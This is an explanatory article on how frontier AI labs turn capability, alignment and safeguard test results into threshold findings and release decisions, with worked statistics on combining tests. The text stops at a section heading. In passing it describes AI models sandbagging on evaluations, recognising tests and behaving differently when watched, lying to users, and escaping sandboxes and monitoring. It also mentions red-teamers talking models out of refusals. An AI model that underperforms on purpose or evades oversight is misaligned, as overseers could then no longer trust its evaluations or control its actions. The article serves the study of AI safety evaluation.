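# How large AI labs combine internal safety evaluations into an overall judgement

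## Evaluations, thresholds and the path to a release decision

Large AI labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test each new model before they release it. Some of these tests assess the risk of severe harm by checking whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into protected computer systems, and whether it might do serious damage without anyone asking it to. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out the company's rules for this work, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

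Several teams test a model for different things, and no single test is enough to decide whether it may be released. Someone then has to turn their results into a finding on each risk area, such as biology or cybersecurity, and combine those findings into an overall judgement about the model.

### Three kinds of evidence

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, here mostly abilities that could help cause severe harm. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, describes one example. Testers set biology novices a series of technical tasks, give some of them the model and the others only ordinary online resources, and compare the two groups' results. Most capability evaluations are cheaper than this, and many are essentially exams that a computer can mark.

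An alignment evaluation measures how a model tends to behave. Testers might give the model many realistic tasks and look for cases where it lies to the user or tries to break out of the closed software environment it runs in.

Safeguard tests measure how well a model's safeguards hold up. A safeguard is anything that lowers the chance of harm, such as training the model to refuse, monitoring its use or restricting who gets access. In a typical test, the company asks people ("red-teamers") to play the attacker and try to talk the model out of its refusals. Testers record how often the red-teamers succeed for a given amount of effort.

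Testers run capability evaluations with the model's protections off, to learn what an attacker could get out of it, and safeguard tests with the protections on, to learn whether they work. OpenAI used to test safeguards by running the capability evaluations a second time on the protected model. In 2025 it dropped that method as flawed and now assesses each safeguard separately. The method was weak because a model that refuses a tester's standard question may still answer a more cunning user.

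A capability evaluation is reliable only if testers work to draw out the model's full ability, a process called elicitation. When a model fails a task, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have prompted it badly, left out a useful tool or run into a refusal. OpenAI commits to testing the model at its strongest settings, in a version that rarely refuses, with the best available scaffolding (software that gives a model tools and lets it work through many steps). If the company plans to publish the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), testers should also retrain it for the dangerous task, since an attacker could do the same.

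OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to draw out a model's abilities after its release. A model may also perform below its ability when tested, which researchers call sandbagging. A low score is therefore weaker evidence than a high one, since a model that fails a dangerous task in testing may still be able to complete it.

### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

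A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it does when it finds them. The research non-profit METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first version of its policy that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with such a policy. These policies began as voluntary promises, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. OpenAI (2026) has since published a separate document to show how its practices fit the Californian and European rules, while keeping its Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

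Most frameworks are based on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, described in words, at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research. A model at High needs sufficient safeguards before the company deploys it, while a model at Critical needs them during development as well.

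Anthropic has loosened the link between capability thresholds and their consequences. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company's original policy tied each capability level to required safeguards and promised a pause if Anthropic could not put them in place. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. For each threshold, its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists what Anthropic itself plans to do and what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic does not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

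A test score alone cannot show whether a model has reached a threshold of this sort. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold in biology when it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. If a model beats most virologists on a written test about laboratory procedures that have gone wrong, that doesn't establish how much it would help a novice, who must also find materials and equipment and would have made some progress without the model. Someone has to judge whether troubleshooting was what held novices back, how much of the advice they could use, and how much help counts as "meaningful". The Frontier Model Forum describes translating test results into a judgement about a threshold as one of the most challenging parts of such an assessment.

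A threshold that includes a number can still depend on judgement. One of Anthropic's tests for automated AI research is a doubling of the rate of AI progress, provided that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Evaluators cannot measure that doubling by examining a single model, and they have to judge whether automation contributed enough to it. According to METR, the developers xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores. It is easier to tell whether a model has crossed their thresholds, but harder to establish whether the chosen benchmark measures the danger at all.

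OpenAI fixes some test scores in advance as warning signs ("indicative thresholds") but leaves the finding itself to "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its model Astra had Critical ability in cybersecurity. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and a few days of test results. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified the model. On 1 September, after more evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* said that the company now believed Astra met the threshold, which is a description in words.

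### The path from test to release

OpenAI and Anthropic follow much the same steps. Testing teams run the evaluations, and they or their colleagues write up the results. OpenAI does this in a Capabilities Report, with a Safeguards Report where the model needs safeguards, while Anthropic uses a Risk Report, which covers all deployed models and appears every three to six months. Internal reviewers then examine the case. OpenAI has a standing body for this, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), while Anthropic asks for comments from staff and usually from some trusted outsiders. The chief executive or a delegate then makes the decision at OpenAI, while at Anthropic the chief executive makes it together with the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who is in charge of carrying out the policy. The board then oversees the decision, and at Anthropic so does the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body outside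 management. Finally, the developer publishes a document, usually the system card issued with a release.

OpenAI's advisory group assesses whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards suffice, then makes recommendations to the leadership. The leadership can reject them or decide without the group's participation. The chief executive or a delegate decides whether to release the model and accept the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after safeguards. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. At Anthropic, reviewers also give advice, and the two executives make the decision. The board and the trust normally learn of it afterwards, but they must explicitly approve it when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the dangers that other developers' models pose anyway.

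Whoever picks the tests, decides when to stop elicitation or selects the observations for the report determines what reviewers see, yet no framework lists these choices as decisions. The Frontier Model Forum favours separating those who test from those who decide, because this shields technical staff from launch pressure. However, the decision-makers may then know the tests only from a summary.

OpenAI recently began requiring a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use by employees, and another before external release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The company says its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, but doesn't say how often.

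### Results without a common unit

The reviewers' first difficulty is that results come in different forms. An exam gives a percentage, a trial with novices gives a difference between two groups, and red-teaming gives a number of successful attacks in a given number of hours. An alignment evaluation may give a handful of worrying transcripts among thousands of ordinary ones. Different specialists produce these results, often by testing different versions of the model, such as a variant without refusals or a snapshot from earlier in training. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers are looking for ways to carry results over from one snapshot to the next, but that the techniques are not yet reliable.

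Developers also have limited time for testing. According to the Forum, comparing a model with earlier ones on automated benchmarks takes days. Studying a model near a threshold more closely takes from a few days to a couple of weeks after testers receive it, and longer if they find something unexpected. The trials that most closely resemble real attacks need so many people and so much money that the Forum doubts developers can run them for every model.

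More time would not give labs a common unit for combining evaluation results. Suppose a trial finds that 10 per cent of novices complete a task with the model and 5 per cent without it. The simplest estimate of the added risk would multiply the number of people who would attempt an attack by the rise in each one's chance of success and by the harm a success would do. The trial estimates only the rise in the chance of success, and only for a harmless stand-in task. It may overstate the danger, since the organisers provide the laboratory and the goal that a real attacker would have to find alone. It may also understate the danger, since a small trial can miss a real effect. In 2025 the Forum found no consensus on how to turn the results of even the most realistic simulation into a figure for risk. Even if labs had such a figure for biology, they could not add it to a rate of deceptive behaviour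 or a count of software flaws.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

It helps to separate what the tests showed, what the results mean for risk, and whether that risk is acceptable. In the example of the novices, the tests showed a rise from 5 to 10 per cent. Whether this makes an attack noticeably more likely has to be inferred, and depends on how many people would try and what other obstacles they would face. Whether the company should still release the model depends on the model's benefits, what rival models already allow, and how much danger anyone may impose on the public. Better testing helps with the inference about risk, but it cannot determine how much danger is acceptable.

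Anthropic keeps the three apart in its Risk Reports, which must give the evidence from evaluations, then assess the remaining risk, then explain whether the benefits justify it. OpenAI's central phrase combines the last two. Its safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and a reader cannot tell from a verdict in those words whether the reviewers thought the risk was small or thought it was worth taking. People discussing releases also blur these distinctions when they say "the model did not cross the threshold", which sounds like a test result but is an interpretation of one.

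### Public rules and private deliberation

The rules are public but change fast. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since 2023, five of them in the first seven months of 2026. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In late September, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI was still working out how to require safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

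Companies keep most details of individual release decisions private. OpenAI commits to recording its advisory group's decisions and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary. Anthropic promises to show the unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 of its staff. Outsiders get the published version and seldom see the drafts, the objections or any vote. Independent research is also limited. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, which is useful for comparing companies' promises but cannot show whether they kept them. The Frontier Model Forum's account is closer to actual practice, but it comes from the industry itself and does not describe any individual company.

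In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would work with it as "embedded assessors". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

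## From test results to a finding on one risk area

Suppose the reviewers need a finding on biological risk. They may have the model's exam scores, ratings from experts who worked with it, the results of a small trial and the testers' notes. They first have to decide how much to trust each source. They then need a rule for combining them, and the choice of rule can change the finding even if every score stays the same.

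Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, issued on 1 September, shows many of these decisions. Both names refer to the same model. Fable 5.1 is the public version, while Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users. Anthropic has two capability thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model meets the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use such weapons. It meets the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new kind of weapon.

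### How much a single result is worth

Refusals can lower a model's test scores, so Anthropic ran the tests that provoke them on a "helpful-only" copy of the model, without the safeguards that make it decline harmful requests. This copy came from an earlier point in training, so its scores are those of a slightly different model from the one Anthropic released. It also still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks.

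Anthropic acknowledged in the June 2026 system card for the previous model, Claude Mythos 5, that it had not directly compared the helpful-only copy with the final model, though it expected them to be about equally capable. By September, Anthropic suspected that some weaknesses were more pronounced in the helpful-only copy of Mythos 5.1 than in the final model, which modestly reduced its confidence in the assessment. The difference matters because Anthropic's main argument for placing Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 was a list of weaknesses that red-teamers had found, mostly while working with the copy. Anthropic also writes in a summary near the start of the card that all the evaluations ran on the final model, which seems inconsistent with its own detailed account.

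A refusal is usually easy to spot in a transcript, but weak elicitation is harder because the model attempts the task and fails. One of Anthropic's tests, built with the company Dyno Therapeutics, gives the model a set of RNA sequences, each with a score from an experiment that is not described to the model. The model must predict the scores of further sequences and design new ones that score highly. It has two hours of tool use in the standard version, while another version gives it 24 hours, a larger text budget and eight graded reports from an earlier model's attempts. Mythos 5.1 did better on every measure with the extra time and material, so an assessor who had seen only the standard scores would have underestimated its ability.

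Results from human testers vary in the same way. Among the chemists who tested Mythos 5, those with more expertise got more out of it. Anthropic's own science fellows, who red-teamed Mythos 5.1 at the company's request, found that they had to use their own knowledge of the subject to frame useful questions. A panel's rating therefore depends on its members' expertise as well as on the model.

Anthropic has publicly admitted to weak elicitation. In October 2024, after a year under the first version of its policy, it reviewed its own compliance. The results are in its log of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026). Some evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as best-of-N, in which testers let the model answer many times and keep the best answer, and chain-of-thought prompting, in which they ask it to reason step by step. Anthropic had also completed its latest evaluations three days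 after the three-month deadline. It had replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy without amending the policy, although the text arguably required an amendment. In one area, it had not designed its tests to establish the safety margin that the policy called for, because nobody at the company could confidently predict that margin.

Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. It began to track gaps in elicitation systematically and clarified the ambiguous passages. It also extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six to give testers more time, since they had used the three-day delay to improve their elicitation. For anyone relying on the findings, the missing techniques were a more serious lapse than the delay, because a badly prompted test can hide an ability.

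Sample size limits what even a well-run test can establish. Anthropic gave each model eight attempts at the RNA task, which may be enough to compare two averages but reveals little about rare successes. A model that failed all eight attempts could still have a true success rate as high as 31 per cent (at the usual 95 per cent confidence level), and an attacker could try far more than eight times.

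Trials with people are smaller still. In June Anthropic's chemistry trial compared seven chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet. Its biology planning exercise gave six teams 16 hours to design a defence of rice crops against an engineered fungus. Each team paired a biologist with someone skilled at using language models. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams outperformed every specialist team on scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But if the two kinds of team were equally good, generalists would take both top places one time in five by chance, and that outcome would not be very rare even if the specialists had a modest advantage.

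Anthropic repeated the exercise for Mythos 5.1 with five teams, and this time the specialists did marginally better. The graders still could not reliably tell generalist submissions from specialist ones, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Together, the exercises support the claim that generalists using the model come close to specialists using it, at least in this scenario, but they can't establish which group is better.

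Averages can also hide disagreement within a small panel. Anthropic describes three chemists' ratings of Mythos 5.1. Two found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it zero, the rating for a model that offers nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search, so the average matches none of their ratings. The third chemist may have had higher standards, a harder problem or less luck with prompts, and an assessor would have to find out which before deciding how much weight to give the rating.

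Some tests have become too easy to serve as a warning. On a virology exam that includes images, experts average 0.22, and Anthropic regards any score at or above that level as notable. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, Mythos 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Opus 5, released between them, scored 0.55. All three are so far above 0.22 that an assessor learns nothing new from a model passing it. The small differences between them aren't reliable either, since Opus 5 beat Mythos 5 by 0.59 to 0.56 on an older version of the same exam. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to replace tests that no longer separate successive models, and to word the same question in several ways so that a score does not depend on one phrasing.

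When no harder test is available, assessors have to rely on other evidence. Recent models have beaten the best human scores on many of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research, and the company did not run those tests on Mythos 5.1. It relied mainly on its staff's experience of using the model in their own work and on measures of how fast the company's research is progressing. The model did not seem close to replacing a researcher in that work. Anthropic keeps many of the progress measures out of the public version of its Risk Report. This evidence may be a better guide than tests that every new model passes, but outsiders cannot reproduce it. In February 2026, Anthropic described the assessments needed to rule out that a model has reached its research threshold as "more subjective than we would like".

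An assessor can be too quick to discount a test. Anthropic measures whether a model can run a campaign to manipulate public opinion, and the helpful-only copy of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range it associates with one of its thresholds. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appears saturated and uses simulated people as targets. Both are good reasons to doubt the score, but the targets were simulated from the start, so an assessor who discounts a high score for that reason should discount a low one equally.

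Models that recognise a test create a different problem. Testers can count how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it may be in a test, but the count misses cases where the model recognises the test without mentioning it. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's warning about this problem in the model of that name, released in February 2026. The model mentioned tests less often than its predecessor, but further analysis suggested that it could often tell a test from real use without saying so.

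For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic tried to look beyond the model's written reasoning by using a tool that converts the model's internal activity at a given word into a plain English description. In one long simulated conversation, a user had become heavily dependent on the model, which supported them and kept pointing them towards friends and a therapist. Nothing in the conversation mentioned grading, but the tool's descriptions repeatedly referred to the conversation as a graded exercise. These descriptions may be wrong. If they are right, the model's good conduct there is weaker evidence of how it would treat a real user.

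In a capability evaluation, the corresponding worry is sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. Anthropic had another model read 500 randomly chosen transcripts from the biology tests and 300 from the cyber tests, and it found no real sign of sandbagging. Taken at face value, the biology result means that fewer than about one transcript in 170 contains visible sandbagging. But the check works only if sandbagging leaves a trace in the text, and Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at controlling what appears in its own reasoning. If a model does sandbag, OpenAI's framework requires testers either to find a form of elicitation that overcomes it or to assume a cautious upper bound on what the model can do.

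### Rules for combining results

The rule for combining results can matter even with two tests. Anthropic has two long virology tasks in which the model plans how to obtain a dangerous virus, and it considers a score above 0.80 on either task notable. Mythos 5 scored 0.77 and 0.91, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. Both models are a concern if one notable score is enough, but only Mythos 5.1 is if both scores must be notable. Averaging the two scores gives 0.84 for each model.

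Letting any one test decide makes the most sense when a missed danger would be far worse than a false alarm. It also suits thresholds that a model can reach in several ways. For example, a model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal. Good evidence of either ability is enough. The drawback is that each additional test adds another chance of a false alarm, which puts developers who test thoroughly at a disadvantage.

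Requiring every test to show danger makes sense when the tests cover successive steps that an attacker must complete. The Frontier Model Forum describes "bottleneck assessments", which check whether a model can remove the obstacles that experts think hold attackers back. If novices fail because they lack laboratory skills, and the model cannot supply those skills, its help with ordering materials adds little risk. One negative result can then justifiably outweigh several positive ones. But a lab may wrongly clear a dangerous model if the testers ran that test badly or the experts were wrong about what holds attackers back.

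A majority rule stops one bad test from deciding the finding in either direction. But it counts a multiple-choice exam as much as a realistic trial, and anyone can shift the majority by adding a few more exams of the same kind.

A weighted score gives better tests more influence. Assessors can calculate the weights if they know how often each test errs. Suppose a test raises an alarm for 80 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of harmless ones. An alarm is then eight times as likely from a dangerous model as from a harmless one, so it multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by eight. A clean result comes from 20 per cent of dangerous models and 90 per cent of harmless ones, so it divides the odds by 4.5. The assessor starts with a prior estimate of the odds and adjusts it for each result in turn. The error rates are hard to find, however. To measure how often a test misses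 a dangerous model, testers would need a collection of models already known to be dangerous, and no such collection exists for new biological weapons.

Experts who judge the results as a whole don't need explicit error rates, and they can consider things a formula leaves out, such as a grading mistake, a weakness shared by several tests, or a single transcript in which the model solves a problem they thought it could not. But outsiders cannot recalculate a judgement, and the experts usually know which conclusion would delay the release. They can reduce the influence of that knowledge by writing down beforehand which results would change their minds.

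An example shows how much the choice of rule matters. Suppose five tests check a model for the same dangerous ability. Each gives a false alarm for 10 per cent of harmless models and misses 20 per cent of dangerous ones, and their errors are independent. If one alarm is enough to flag a model, a harmless model gets through only when all five tests clear it. The chance of that is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, so 41 per cent of harmless models are flagged. A dangerous model gets through only when all five tests miss it, which has a probability of 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 per cent. The last column of the table adds a 10 per cent chance that poor elicitation prevents all five tests from detecting the ability.

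| Alarms needed for a finding of danger | False alarms | Misses | Misses with the shared fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 41% | 0.03% | 10% |
| Two of five | 8.1% | 0.7% | 10.6% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 5.8% | 15% |
| All five | 0.001% | 67% | 71% |

If errors are independent, an assessor can get almost any level of protection by lowering the number of alarms required. Requiring two alarms out of five looks like a good choice, because it protects almost as well as requiring any one and removes four fifths of the false alarms.

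With the shared fault, misses under "any one" rise from about 3 in 10,000 to 1 in 10. No rule for combining the results can bring them below that, because when the fault occurs, no test raises an alarm. Using ten tests of the same kind instead of five would leave misses under "any one" at 1 in 10 and raise false alarms to 65 per cent. Halving the chance of poor elicitation would roughly halve the misses. So once a developer has a few reasonable tests, it usually gains more from better elicitation, or from a method with different weaknesses, than from another similar test.

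Tests can share faults other than poor elicitation. If the threat model (the developer's account of how an attack would happen) is wrong, all the tests built on it may measure the wrong thing. A model that recognises tests may hold back in all of them. In Anthropic's September assessment, the expert ratings and several of the virology scores came from the same helpful-only copy, so a defect in that copy would have lowered them all. The RNA task ran on the final model and had a different design, so it is a more valuable check than its score alone would suggest.

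### OpenAI's procedure

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an assessment starts with automated tests and ends with judgement, but the company must first decide whether a model needs assessing. The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, any AI agent that substantially extends the limits of what AI can do (even if only employees will use it), and major changes to an existing model, such as publishing its weights. It covers a minor update only if the model's abilities have grown unexpectedly. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) settles unclear cases.

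OpenAI then runs its "Scalable Evaluations" on every covered model. These are automated tests that measure proxies for the dangerous ability. The biology tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to its release. Each test has its own indicative threshold. Staff submit the scores to SAG in a Capabilities Report, along with any observations that should affect how the reviewers interpret them.

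SAG can find that the model has or has not crossed the capability threshold, or ask for more evidence through a "deep dive". Deep dives are slower and more expensive studies, which may include red-teaming by specialists, laboratory trials, tests by an outside organisation, or anything else SAG requests.

The framework is more specific about low scores than about high ones. If the automated tests stay below their indicative thresholds, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) may conclude that the model lacks the dangerous ability and recommend no further action. If some scores are above, SAG can accept them as evidence that the model has crossed the capability threshold or order a deep dive. The framework doesn't specify how many scores must be above, or how strongly a deep dive must contradict them for SAG to set them aside. OpenAI leaves this to "holistic judgment", and its only example of a factor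 in that judgement is how robust the test methods were.

This order of work is much better at correcting false alarms than at correcting misses. If SAG looks further whenever any of the five tests in the example raises an alarm, it will look further at 41 per cent of harmless models, and a good deep dive can clear most of them. But in the 10 per cent of cases where poor elicitation keeps every test from raising an alarm, SAG has little reason to order a deep dive. OpenAI partly guards against this by planning periodic deep dives to check that the automated tests still track the real danger, and by including the uncertainty about elicitation in its assessments. SAG may also ask for further study of any model that seems to be nearing a Critical threshold.

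OpenAI wants its tests to have both high recall (the share of dangerous models they catch) and high precision (the share of alarms that are correct). These aims conflict when dangerous models are rare. If one model in twenty has the ability, the "any one" rule catches nearly all of them, but almost nine alarms in ten are false. Requiring three alarms out of five cuts the false share to about 15 per cent but misses one dangerous model in 17. The framework sets no target for either measure, so SAG has to decide in each case how many false alarms to accept in order to catch a real danger.

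In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, which was neither of the two findings listed in its framework. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary. When evidence is thin, a model ordinarily counts as below a threshold, but a "cannot rule out" standard reverses the burden of proof and makes thin evidence a reason for caution.

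### Which results would have changed Anthropic's biology findings

Anthropic already uses something like "cannot rule out" for its lower biological threshold, CB-1. It finds it hard to establish with full confidence whether its recent models meet the threshold, so it treats them as if they do and applies the matching protections. Only strikingly poor results could have changed that for Mythos 5.1. The model scored far above Anthropic's notable level on the virology exam and passed that level on both long virology tasks, though only narrowly on one.

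The finding on CB-2 was less conclusive. Anthropic had set two benchmarks for the RNA task, using the results of 57 people at the top of the American job market in machine learning for biology. A model exceeds the first if its average beats three quarters of them, and the second if its average beats the best person. Mythos 5.1 exceeded the first, and one of its eight runs on the prediction part beat the best human. It also passed the benchmark on a second task, predicting whether modified shells of a harmless virus would assemble correctly.

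Anthropic did not conclude from these scores that the model had reached CB-2, and higher scores probably would not have changed that. The company describes both tasks as early indicators of abilities that are necessary but not sufficient for designing new biological agents. A very low score could therefore have supported a finding that the model was below the threshold, but no score on these tasks could have shown that it was above.

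The expert ratings were closer to what CB-2 describes. Red-teamers rated the model's help from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare and crucial insights of the kind a world-leading expert could give. The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields, and nobody gave a 4. Several 4s from independent experts would have been the clearest reason to change the finding, though Anthropic does not state how many it would have needed.

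Anthropic based its conclusion on weaknesses in the model that it considered disqualifying. The model seldom produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and it tended to return to the same design however they prompted it. It offered overoptimistic plans and retracted them only when challenged. It sometimes misreported the conclusions of published studies, and it gave estimates without caveats, even though they turned out to be guesses. Better prompting and software reduced these failures, but the lack of new ideas and the gaps in knowledge remained even after persistent effort.

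This reasoning treats independent thinking as a bottleneck, so the model's strength elsewhere cannot make up for its weakness there. That is a reasonable way to apply a threshold about replacing scarce experts, but it makes the finding depend heavily on the people who looked for new ideas and on the helpful-only copy they used. If the final model had shown better judgement than the copy, the main support for the finding would have weakened.

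Anthropic called its June finding on Mythos 5 a "much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It regarded the planning exercise with rice as the strongest single sign of CB-2 ability. It thought the model could probably speed up a well-resourced expert team working on a new biological weapon and materially improve the team's chances of success, and might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas. Anthropic still placed Mythos 5 below the threshold because the model could not replace most forms of world-class expertise.

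Anthropic could therefore have reached a different finding on Mythos 5 from the same results if it had read the threshold differently. If replacing experts in a few areas were enough to meet CB-2, the company would have found it much harder to conclude that the model fell below it. Anthropic had revised the wording of this threshold on 26 May, shortly before releasing the model, and said the new text better matched the threat it was worried about. The corresponding threshold in its March 2025 policy covered models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. A model that materially improves an expert team's chances would be hard to place below that threshold.

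The thresholds for individual tests can change too, although setting them in advance protects against wishful interpretation only if they stay the same from one model to the next. One test asks the model to design fragments of DNA that would assemble into dangerous viruses while evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on their orders. In June, Anthropic's threshold for "high concern" required a model to evade every screening method for at least one virus. In September, it required a model to meet five criteria for all ten viruses on every method. Mythos 5.1 met all five criteria for one virus. Anthropic has doubts about this test because its automatic grading can pass designs that would not work and reject some that might, and it intends to drop the test.

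Google DeepMind also bases its finding on a broader assessment. Google DeepMind (2025) describes building holistic assessments of each model around a core of "early-warning evaluations". These assessments systematically identify the risks, comprehensively analyse the model's capabilities and end with an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. In April 2026 the company added "tracked capability levels" in some areas. Under this method, a high score in biology or cybersecurity would start a closer analysis, much as crossing an indicative threshold can at OpenAI, and the finding would rest on that analysis. Unlike Anthropic, Google DeepMind makes the decision about acceptable risk part of the assessment. A finding could therefore change because the company had become less willing to accept a risk, even if its estimate of the model's abilities had stayed the same.

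Instead of fully assessing a new model, developers sometimes compare it with one they have already judged. The Frontier Model Forum calls this quicker method a relative capability assessment. In June 2026 Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 had not reached its threshold for automated AI research, because the model was less capable than Mythos 5 on every automated test. A higher score than Mythos 5 on any one of those tests would have invalidated this reasoning. In July Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5 posed no greater biological and chemical risk than Mythos 5.

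Comparisons of this kind save a lot of work, but they carry over any error in the original finding. If Anthropic was wrong in June to place Mythos 5 below CB-2, its conclusion about Opus 5 a month later gives no independent reassurance. The September assessment of Mythos 5.1 included new red-teaming, but it also relied partly on the earlier finding, because Anthropic argued that the new model had not significantly improved on the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5 below the threshold. A series of models could also cross a threshold through gains that are each too small to overturn the finding on the previous model.

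## From separate findings to an overall judgement of risk

Once reviewers have a finding on each risk area, they have to judge how dangerous the model is as a whole, with its safeguards in place. A model may have reached a threshold in biology but not in AI research, and the company may trust the model's refusals more than its own monitoring. OpenAI and Anthropic have both changed how they combine such findings and now rely on written arguments and judgement.

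### OpenAI's scorecard and the worst-category rule

OpenAI (2023) used a scorecard in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, covering four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, the model's ability to act on its own, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI rated the risk in each as low, medium, high or critical, first without safeguards and then with them. It could release a model only if all four ratings with safeguards were medium or lower, and could develop it further only if all four were high or lower. Both decisions therefore depended on the highest of the four ratings with safeguards.

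OpenAI chose this rule because a model's abilities improve at different rates, and it wanted to act as soon as any one of them became dangerous. The rule also removes the need for a common unit, since reviewers never add a biology result to a cyber result. A harmless rating in persuasion therefore cannot offset a dangerous one in biology.

A worst-category rule ignores every risk except the largest. Suppose a model creates a 2 per cent yearly risk of catastrophe through biology, 1 per cent through cyberattacks and 3 per cent through its own actions, and that the three are independent. The chance of a year without any catastrophe is 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.97, or 94.1 per cent, so the chance of at least one is 5.9 per cent. The rule gives 3 per cent. Over ten years, the chance of at least one catastrophe rises to 46 per cent, while the rule gives 26 per cent. The rule's result also stays the same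 when the company reduces the smaller risks. If the company eliminated the biological risk, the total yearly risk would fall to 4 per cent, but the rule would still give 3 per cent.

Assuming independence makes little difference here. The chance of at least one catastrophe could fall as low as 3 per cent if they tended to happen in the same years, and would be 6 per cent if no two ever did. When risks are small, adding them gives a reasonable estimate of the total.

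Adding up the separate findings still misses cases where an ability in one area weakens the safeguards in another. OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that its risk categories were likely to interact, and gave an example in its 2025 framework. A model that is good at hacking and can work for long periods without direction might get past the company's sandboxes and monitoring, and OpenAI could then lose track of all the other risks too. A worrying finding in cybersecurity is therefore also a reason to trust the safeguards against biological misuse less.

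### What the Safeguards Report added

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI dropped the low and medium levels, which it said had played no part in its work. It also replaced the scorecard's second rating with a separate judgement of whether the safeguards are good enough. Staff prepare for this judgement by writing a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the planned release could lead to severe harm and matches each one with the safeguards and security controls meant to prevent it. The report also describes how well those measures work, how much risk remains, and any important limits to the information.

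For each safeguard, staff choose a measure of its effectiveness and a level it must reach. They might measure refusals by the effort red-teamers need to get round them, monitoring by the share of harmful uses it catches, and identity checks by the number of accounts a red-teamer can open undetected. The safeguards must address every plausible known route to harm, but one kind of safeguard can be enough for a given route. For example, OpenAI could address a route solely by restricting access to users it trusts.

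SAG, the company's advisory group, bases its judgement on four inputs:

- the model's level of capability in the area, taken from the Capabilities Report
- the ways in which that capability could cause severe harm, with expert advice where needed
- the safeguards and the evidence that they work
- the baseline risk from other developers' models

SAG can then recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. OpenAI assigns no weights to the four inputs. A more capable model presumably needs better safeguards, but the framework has no scale for how much better they must be.

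A model that reaches High in any area also needs a report on safeguards against misalignment, meaning harm the model causes by itself. Alignment evaluations are part of the evidence for that report. OpenAI might argue that the model follows instructions reliably, that it cannot carry out a long attack alone, or that its permissions are too narrow for it to do damage.

One area with inadequate safeguards is still enough to block a release, as it was in 2023. But the framework doesn't require SAG to add up the residual risks. Three areas could each pass with a small risk remaining, and nobody would have to consider whether the total was still small.

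### Why two safeguards may be no better than one

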